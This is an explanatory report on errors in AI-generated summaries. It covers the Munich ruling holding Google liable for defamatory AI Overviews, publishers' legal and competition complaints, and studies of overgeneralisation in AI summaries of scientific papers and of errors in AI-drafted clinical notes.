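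People could find these Overviews without already suspecting the publisher, because Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" as the next word when they typed the company's name. As evidence of what the Overviews had contained, the publishers produced emails in which one man had sent copies of them to another. The case, like that of Apple's notifications, depended on somebody saving a copy.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

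Later Overviews were different, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text, so the complaint may not have caused the change.

### Whether the summary is Google's own speech

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine only has to act after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of their rights. A company that lists billions of other people's pages cannot check them all, and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews, since they only present information from those pages. It also argued that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies.

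The Munich judges ruled that the Overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The Overviews also answered the question in new wording, arranged the supposed features of the scam under new headings, and ended with advice for customers. Only Google controls the model and algorithms that produce them.

The reasons for protecting search engines did not apply either. Google can compare an Overview with the pages it is based on without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the internet without Overviews. The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not have taken action against the law firm, because it had never accused them of anything. If Google had been required to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some work to disprove would have stayed up.

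Google's lawyers argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that readers could check, but held that whoever makes a false statement remains responsible for it even if further research would disprove it. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts already hold publishers liable for a front-page claim that makes sense by itself, because many people read no further. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

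The browsing records support the judges on this point, since people hardly ever click the links in a summary. Google still repeated the argument after the ruling, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood in this case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The German law firm SKW Schwarz, which compares the ruling with another German decision on AI output, concludes that once a court treats an AI text as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle as liable as if it had written the text itself.

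Under the ruling, Google might not be liable for an error that nobody has reported. The judges suggested that its duty to check an Overview might begin only when someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because these publishers had complained by email and through the form.

The judges' strongest argument also depended on the summary being unfaithful. If the law firm itself had wrongly accused the publishers and the Overview had repeated the accusation faithfully, the claim would have been on a linked page. Google's defence would probably still have failed, because the judges rejected a similar one about customer reviews. Google had pointed to reviews complaining of poor service and undelivered subscriptions, and the judges replied that it had made such claims its own by rewording them. They also required Google to show that the damaging claims were true, which anonymous reviews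 could not do.

### What the injunction covers

The publishers obtained an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but does not award damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law does not require fault for this kind of order.

The order covers the listed statements as they appeared in the two Overviews and is not tied to a particular search. It therefore suits the problem better than Google's removal of Overviews for two questions about liver tests, which left reworded questions unaffected. The judges also refused to limit the order to Germany. They found it irrelevant that the false text had disappeared, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its model would produce the same claims again.

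Google may find the order hard to obey for the same reason. It has to stop a model that rarely writes the same text twice from repeating certain claims in any recognisable form. The safest course is probably to show no Overview when people search for these companies, though this would also remove true statements about them.

The judges refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. Working with a debt collector is not especially shameful, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and they had not done so.

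The other refusal matters more for distortion in general. The publishers wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither Overview contained that claim, although a reader might have inferred it. According to the judges, a hidden claim is unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers are bound to infer it. A person harmed by an omission would often struggle to meet that test. If a summary of the Aldbrook item left out the cracked beams, a reader who decided that the council closed the pool for no good reason would be drawing their own conclusion, and many judges would probably let the summary stand.

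Google has said that it will appeal. In Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), a spokesperson says that Google invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the case concerns "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how Overviews work in general. That fairly describes the claims in dispute, but the judges' reasons would apply to any Overview that combines several pages into new statements. There seems to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

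### Two American defamation suits

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company said it learned of the error from customers who cancelled contracts and explained that they had read about the supposed lawsuit on Google.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit that Mark Walters, a radio host, had brought over a ChatGPT summary. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a case brought by a gun-rights group. The summary contained a false claim that Walters had embezzled the group's money, although he had nothing to do with that group's case.

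She reasoned that ChatGPT had carried warnings that it could make mistakes, and that Riehl had soon established that the accusation was false and had never published it. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. He could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The Munich court rejected the defence that readers could have followed the links, whereas in Georgia the warnings and the journalist's own doubts helped defeat the claim. The Georgia approach looks generous to AI companies, because the experiments on warnings suggest that a standing notice changes readers' behaviour very little. But the Georgia claim was also much weaker on its facts. The accusation against Walters reached one sceptical journalist in a private conversation, while an AI Overview can appear to anyone who searches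 for a company's name.

Defamation law is also of limited use to a publisher whose article Google has summarized badly. The Munich claimants were publishers, but they sued over damage to their own reputations, as any business could have. A newspaper would have to show that the summary damaged the newspaper itself. An invented quotation under its name might do so, but a wrong repair estimate for the Mill Lane pool almost certainly would not.

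### The complaints to the European Commission

The Independent Publishers Alliance, a group of smaller publishers, filed a competition complaint with the European Commission in 2025, dated 30 June in TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*. The publishers said they could not keep their material out of the summaries "without losing their ability to appear" in Google's general results (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). They also asked for a temporary order to prevent "irreparable harm" while the Commission considered the case, according to Search Engine Land's *Google faces EU antitrust complaint over AI Overviews*.

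The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. The two main questions in its press release, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, are whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether it gives itself privileged access to their material, which would put rival developers of AI models at a disadvantage. Neither question concerns whether the summaries are correct.

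In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, whose members are large media companies, added its own complaint. It accuses Google of abusing its dominant position by using journalism without permission, fair payment or an effective way for publishers to refuse. It wants the Commission to give publishers control over the use of their work, information about how Google uses it, and a system of licences and payments. The council's chairman, Christian Van Thillo, also warns of "eroded reader trust", but its list of remedies does not include a way to correct false summaries.

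French publishers also complained after Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026. An alliance of newspapers filed a complaint with the French competition authority on 11 August. The alliance's statement, reproduced in CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026), accuses Google of breaking commitments from 2022 by launching the features before negotiating in good faith.

Five other French organisations complained to the European Commission on 29 October. They represent magazines, specialised publications, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, lists their concerns as visibility, traffic, business models and the lack of control over their content. The organisations have not published the complaint, and their public statement contains no traffic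 figures. Position Zéro's *AI Overviews* (2026) reports that they want to add documents and observations from French publishers to the Commission's ongoing investigation.

That investigation is still open. It has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*, and could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million over its search services under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, but that decision does not cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

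### Britain's order and Google's opt-out

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority moved faster. It can set rules for companies with "strategic market status", meaning lasting market power in an important digital activity. The European Parliament's research service reports that Google's status in search covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode (EPRS, 2025). In June 2026 the authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search without harming their ordinary search rankings. Google announced the same day that it would offer such an opt-out worldwide.

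The opt-out formally gives publishers a choice, but the European Commission was not convinced that it settles their complaint. In July it sent them a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that a publisher that stays in lets Google answer readers' questions with its reporting, while one that opts out loses its place in the part of the page that people see first.

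A single publisher also has little to gain by opting out if its competitors stay, since Google can summarize their reports of the same event. If many publishers opted out together, the summaries might get noticeably worse and Google might have to negotiate. One view at a Press Gazette event in July was that it would be a "travesty" if publishers did not take the chance to opt out. But Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, also reports that publishers who sign new deals with Google give up the right to opt out, so those who take the money can't join a boycott.

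The opt-out does very little to prevent distortion. It gives a newspaper some protection, because Google can't misrepresent an article in a summary if it doesn't summarize it. But the opt-out covers only a publisher's own pages, so it probably would not have helped the Munich publishers. The model had combined material from other people's websites and wrongly connected the publishers with companies described there. Opting out could even make a summary worse. If the Aldbrook newspaper opted out, Google might have to rely on a neighbour's angry post about the pool, which might not mention the cracks in the roof.

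### Lost visits and the missing agreement

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. That figure is the worst case, and the company has an interest in presenting it. The 38% reduction that Agarwal and Sen measured is a better guide to the average effect on searches with an Overview, and is still a serious loss for a business that depends on advertising.

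Google disputes that the summaries harm publishers overall. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were fairly stable from year to year. She also wrote that people were making slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where they do not quickly return to the results. Google did not publish the figures behind these statements.

Both sides could be right about the totals. If people search more often, total clicks can stay stable even though each search produces fewer, and the remaining visits may go to different sites. People who click after reading a summary may also be more interested in the page. But Agarwal and Sen's participants were just as satisfied without Overviews, so Overviews do not seem to have made search better for readers, even though publishers lost visits.

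Google has been blunter about the complaints themselves. In a reply to the European Publishers Council, quoted in Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers’ complaint to EU over AI Overviews*, it dismissed "inaccurate claims" and accused the publishers of trying to hold back a helpful new technology.

In the United States, publishers have so far lost. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, sued Google in 2025 over the traffic and revenue it was losing to AI Overviews. Chegg, an education company, had filed a similar suit earlier that year. Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in both cases at the end of September 2026. Penske had failed to show that Google ever formally agreed to provide traffic in exchange for content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*). The judge found only an "expectation" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).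 The ruling was the second big defeat for publishers in 2026, after another federal court dismissed a similar suit.

Tim Cowen, a lawyer who advises the Independent Publishers Alliance, told reporters that Google had "broken the bargain that underpins the internet", according to DW. For more than twenty years, websites let Google copy their pages and Google sent them readers. Both sides benefited, so nobody had to write the arrangement down, and Judge Mehta would not treat it as an agreement. The European complaints do not depend on an agreement, because a dominant company can break EU competition law by imposing unfair terms.

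### What each route can correct

| Route | Position in early December 2026 | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's online complaint form | Available | One Overview, or all Overviews for one search, if Google agrees |
| The Munich injunction | Enforceable for now; Google has said it will appeal | Listed statements about two companies, whatever the search |
| American defamation suits | OpenAI won in Georgia; Wolf River sued Google in 2025 | Mainly compensation for one person or company |
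| Google's opt-out | Available worldwide since June 2026 | Whether Google uses a publisher's pages in its AI features |
| The European Commission's investigation | Open, with no deadline | Google's terms for all publishers, and possibly the design of its search page |
| Penske's and Chegg's suits | The judge ruled for Google | Nothing, unless a higher court revives them |

Legal routes for dealing with false statements are narrow. A defamation claimant can have one accusation removed after months of work, but the model will go on confusing other companies. The broader routes deal with money and choice. The Commission could force Google to redesign its search page or pay publishers, but the summaries might contain as many errors as before.

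The Munich ruling could still affect the design indirectly. If higher courts uphold it, any false accusation in an Overview could lead to a lawsuit in Germany, so Google would have a reason to check claims about named people and companies more strictly or to show fewer Overviews about them. This would most help people and companies that can afford to sue. It would help less with errors such as a wrong date or a misdescribed comet, because nobody can bring a defamation claim over them.

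None of these routes lets publishers report a distorted summary of their own article and have it corrected quickly. Google's form comes closest, but Google took more than three weeks to ask the Munich publishers a question. Their complaint was also harder to judge than most newspaper complaints would be, because they had to prove that they had no connection with certain other companies, which they did with a sworn statement. A newspaper complaining that a summary left out a qualification only has to send Google the article, which Google already has.

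## Summaries of scientific papers and patient records

A newspaper's editors can recognise a distorted summary of their own article, but most of their readers can't. Scientists and doctors should do better than most readers, because they have learned to question claims in their field and can usually check the original paper or record. A doctor who checks an AI-written note of a consultation also has the advantage of having been there. If expertise protects people from distortion, it should do so in these two cases.

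### How a finding becomes a general claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for conclusions in AI summaries that were broader than those in the original text. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

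One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This presented a past result in one group of patients as a general fact about the drug. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe", although the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote doesn't mention safety.

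A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of finding such a conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the abstracts.

This measure is broad. It includes the dulaglutide summary, but also one in which DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer, which would mislead very few readers. Scientists had themselves drawn at least one generalised conclusion in 54% of the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed whether the summaries were faithful to the originals, but not whether the broader claims were justified, so some of the unfaithful summaries may well have been accurate.

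The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because odds are not frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the share. That would still be a large difference. But experts writing for other experts are a high standard for comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

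### Asking for accuracy

In some tests, the researchers added an instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table gives the results for medical abstracts. Of the 100 originals, 20 had a generalised conclusion, and the figures show how many summaries had one beyond those 20.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
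| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Only Claude did better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction was too vague, since it did not mention tense, dose or sample. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their products summarise results in the past tense, which at least specifies what to preserve.

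Setting the randomness of the model's output to its lowest level also reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, compared with a level close to what ChatGPT is thought to use. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

The study also reports that newer models tended to generalise more, but the evidence is mixed. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 generalised conclusions and DeepSeek 26, both fewer than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The trend comes mostly from ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3.

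Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026, so how common the problem is now is unclear. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models rated scientific conclusions, including general ones without a quantity, and the models gave higher ratings than either group of people. This may help explain the problem, since a model that rates sweeping claims too highly might also write too many of them, though the ratings alone can't show this.

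### Why a claim checker may pass it

The dulaglutide summary matches the abstract on the drug, the patients and the positive result, so a program that compares the two will find nothing that contradicts the claim that the drug is effective. The program would have to assess whether 26 weeks in a trial justify a statement about young patients in general, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

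Summaries can be rated as well supported even if they generalise too much. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 AI-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers themselves. They rated 91.7% as fully supported and none as unsupported. This is good evidence that the model rarely invented anything. But a scale from supported to unsupported doesn't identify claims that are too broad, and a statement that a paper introduces a new dataset leaves little room to overgeneralise.

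Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether scientists notice overgeneralised conclusions. A doctor who reads that a drug is "effective and safe" would probably want to know the dose and duration, and could open the paper to check. But people often use summaries to decide which papers to skip.

Reading skill may not help much either. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, probably because the summaries left out details that good readers would have used.

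### Invented and omitted content in clinical notes

In medicine, researchers have mostly studied AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record from the conversation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 notes by GPT-4 with transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

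| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Inventions were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so common that they accounted for more than three-quarters of the major errors. The 450 notes contained 370 major errors, or about four for every five notes, which is less reassuring than the percentages per sentence.

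Those totals include experiments that went badly. In one, the software extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. With the best set of instructions, 25 notes contained two major inventions and no major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes such software, and they refined the instructions by testing them repeatedly on the same kind of mock consultation. The best result may therefore be hard to match in a busy clinic, though models have improved greatly since the version of GPT-4 they used.

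*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range for reported rates of invented content from 1.47%, the rate reported by Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. One model flagged possible errors, and the researchers counted an error only if two models from different companies both confirmed it, or if those two disagreed and a third confirmed it. A doctor on the research team agreed that 20 of 21 sampled errors were real, and an outside clinician agreed about 12 of 12.

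Two of the scribes included physical examination findings in their notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The products had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. Fox and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on the standard of review. When they told the reviewing model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of proposed errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes in a sample contained an error.

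Doctors who use AI scribes with real patients also find omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues describe 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of those.

### Notes that clinicians write themselves

Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more invented content than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

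Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Researchers often use such notes as the correct answer when they score AI. All 98 notes differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 differences per note in the two collections. In the larger collection, over half of the differences were missing facts. Counting missing facts as differences is a very strict standard, because a doctor may leave a fact out on purpose to keep the note short.

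Other comparisons favour clinicians more clearly. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a study in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. The human notes scored higher. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The clinicians may have written more carefully for the study than they would at the end of a long day.

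*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports clinicians' ratings of AI and physicians' versions of the notes used when emergency doctors pass a patient to another team. On a scale of one to five, AI notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while physicians' notes averaged 4.90 and 4.50. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation of its own AI notes, which found invented content in 31% of them and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations.

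The AI scribes that researchers have tested seem somewhat worse overall than clinicians writing carefully, mainly because the scribes omit more. But a hospital is choosing between a doctor's own note and an AI draft that a doctor has corrected. The corrected draft could be better if doctors find most of the errors in it.

### Planted errors

In the best-known test of whether doctors notice such errors, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

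According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the drafts, they must have edited roughly another quarter without correcting the error. Doctors can improve a reply's tone without checking its facts, so we can't assume they checked every draft they edited.

The experiment used only four faulty drafts, all of them replies to patients rather than notes or summaries. In one respect the task was harder than reviewing a note, because the doctors had not just spoken to the patients. Still, about one in three is a low detection rate for trained people reading short texts in their own field. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. Model judges are much more uneven, and most of those that Fox and colleagues tested did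 only slightly better than chance on omissions.

*CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags source sentences that a medical summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all members of the research team, reviewed summaries with and without the flags. With flags, the share of omitted content covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. But the number of omissions the clinicians found on their own did not rise significantly, and according to a model's ratings, their edited summaries improved by about the same amount with or without flags. If a larger study finds the same, flagging omissions to doctors won't be enough to get the missing content into the summary.

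One much more encouraging result comes from *For the record*, a review of research on dictation and AI scribes. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers probably find such errors easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, while an invented aspirin allergy reads like a real one.

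### Who signs, and what they check

The clinician who treated the patient normally reviews the draft and signs it. RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports that researchers who compared 11 AI scribes with clinicians want hospitals to use scribes only if clinicians do this. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had tried a scribe in a simulation also expected to be personally responsible for approving every note. One said, "You need to go back and review everything".

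Signing a note makes the signer responsible for it, but doesn't show how carefully anyone read it. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that the system works only if doctors can find the errors and actually do the review, and that the published evidence shows neither. They are especially concerned about trainees, who traditionally learn to reason about a case by writing the note. None of the 25 American medical schools they looked at had a published curriculum that covered AI scribes.

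Doctors' accounts of their own checking vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their notes, 41% said they correct nearly every note, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. About half thought the errors were minor or insignificant. Doctors can only report the errors they noticed, so the true rate is presumably higher.

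Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verify an average of 70% of what AI drafts for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had seen errors checked more. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may be concentrating on the passages most likely to be wrong. That would be sensible if they know which passages those are, but a doctor who checks only the drug doses would miss a description of an examination that never took place.

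### Time to review

No experiment seems to have varied how much time doctors have to review an AI draft, so it is unknown how time pressure affects how many errors they catch. Indirect evidence suggests that it matters. Hospitals buy AI scribes largely to save time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

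Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. A doctor who saw 20 patients in that time and spent one more minute checking each note would lose all the time saved. Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes. They would have more time to check notes, but they also have the least experience of what a correct note should contain.

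*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 patients. They changed only 8.3% of the content on average and rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but they reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything. As drafts improve, doctors will find fewer errors for the same effort, and reading every line will be harder to justify.

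If the doctor who was in the room misses an error, it is much harder for anyone else to catch. The next doctor has only the signed note, and may read it through another AI summary. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted synthetic AI-written content into older hospital records and had language models summarize them. The new summaries included tentative diagnoses that nothing else in the record supported, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. The invented aspirin allergy could spread in the same way, since a summary that repeats it would be faithful to the signed note.

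## How many errors are acceptable at scale

Clinicians make mistakes in the notes they write themselves, so it would be odd to demand that AI summaries contain none. Any company that shows summaries to the public has a very large audience and accepts some number of errors, even if it never states the number. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), a blog post by the Government Digital Service, the team behind the British government's website, cites the regulator Ofcom's figure that 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes.

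One percentage can't settle how many errors are too many. A 1% error rate might consist of misspelled street names or of wrong drug doses, and readers might catch most of the errors or hardly any. A rough model keeps these things apart:

> uncaught harmful errors = summaries × error rate × share of errors that are harmful × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a service produces 10 million summaries a day, 1% contain an error, 5% of those errors are harmful, and somebody catches 10% of the harmful ones. With these invented numbers, 4,500 harmful errors would go uncaught each day.

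| Change | Uncaught harmful errors a day |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 |
| The error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | 2,250 |
| Detection rises from 10% to 55% | 2,250 |
| Detection rises to 55%, but half of the corrections come too late | 3,625 |
| The number of summaries doubles | 9,000 |

Detection helps only if the correction reaches the reader in time, so raising detection to 55% may do less good than halving the error rate, even though the two look equally good. If a patient with pancreatic cancer reads that they should avoid fat and changes their diet that day, they gain little when a charity spots the error a month later.

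Lowering the error rate can reduce the share of errors that people catch. Kelley and colleagues found that some people had stopped checking because the answers were usually right. If a service halved its error rate and detection fell from 55% to 10% as a result, the number of uncaught harmful errors would stay at 2,250.

Disputes about what counts as an error matter less here than one might expect. A strict checker might find errors in 20% of the summaries and consider 0.25% of those errors harmful, while a lenient one might find errors in 1% and consider 5% of them harmful. Both would count 5,000 harmful errors a day, before subtracting any that someone catches. A company that publishes only its error rate therefore leaves out the figure readers most need, which is the share of errors that are harmful.

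With 4,500 uncaught harmful errors a day, about one summary in 2,200 contains one. A person who reads ten summaries a day would encounter such an error roughly every seven months, and many people would accept that for the time they save. A regulator would see 1.6 million of these errors a year. Both views are valid, but a limit on the total alone would be a poor rule, because a small service with a terrible error rate would pass it and a large, careful one might not.

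### No worse than people

If people make as many errors as a model does, banning the model's summaries protects nobody. The longest record of human error comes from newspapers. Since 1936, American researchers have sent published stories to the people quoted in them and asked what was wrong. Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, reproduces a table of results that journalism researcher Scott Maier compiled in 2005. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) did the same research in Europe for *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*.

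| Study | Newspapers | Stories with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | Three American local papers | 46% |
| Brown, 1965 | Weeklies in Oklahoma | 41% |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | Two dailies on the American West Coast | 60% |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | American regional papers | 61%, or 48% for factual errors alone |
| Porlezza and colleagues, surveyed in 2008 | Five Swiss regional papers | 60% for factual errors alone |

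The newest of these figures is 18 years old, and today's rate could be higher or lower. The figures also sound worse than they are. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the people quoted rated factual errors 2.8 on average in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Reporters often disagreed that they had made a mistake. Porlezza and colleagues also surveyed Italy and got 52%, but only 15% of the people they wrote to replied.

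The 48% for newspapers includes misspellings, while the EBU's 20% for significant accuracy problems in AI assistants includes only errors that journalists thought could materially mislead. The two figures therefore don't show that AI assistants are more accurate than newspapers.

Medical papers allow a closer comparison. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked whether references supported the claims citing them, covering about 32,000 references and quotations. It estimates that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented or misused the reference and that 8.0% did so seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. The AI Overviews for trending searches would meet this standard, with 11% of claims unsupported. The health Overviews would fall far short of it, since their cited pages failed to support over 40%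 of the statements that could be checked.

Two texts with the same number of errors may not be equally risky. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared research summaries written by people and by language models. The human errors included bad grammar and a missing word ("inhalation of 100%" instead of "inhalation of 100% oxygen"). The specialists took a lack of mistakes as a sign that AI had written a summary, yet some of the AI summaries contained the false statement that they were systematic reviews. A doctor will notice the missing word but may well believe a false statement about how thorough a review was.

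A summary also adds its own errors to those of the article. If 10% of articles contain an error that matters, the summaries repeat it, and the model adds a new one in 5% of cases, about 14.5% of the summaries will be wrong. A fairer test would compare the errors a model adds with those a human editor adds when summarizing the same articles.

A model can also repeat the same error across many stories, whereas a reporter who misunderstands a council vote gets one story wrong. A model that tends to drop conditions may do so in every story that says a pool, school or road will reopen if something happens.

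### No worse than the alternative

The right way to decide whether an AI summary does more good than harm seems to be to compare it with what readers would otherwise have read, if anything, rather than with a perfect text. If they would have read an angry post by a neighbour of the Mill Lane pool, even a flawed summary of the newspaper's article could leave them better informed. This standard has very different consequences for different products.

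Apple's notification summaries compare badly with what they replaced, which was the publisher's own alert, written to fit the same screen. Almost any error therefore made readers worse off. The standard is lower for search summaries because many searchers would not have opened a source anyway. Even when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, about half of all searches led to no outside site.

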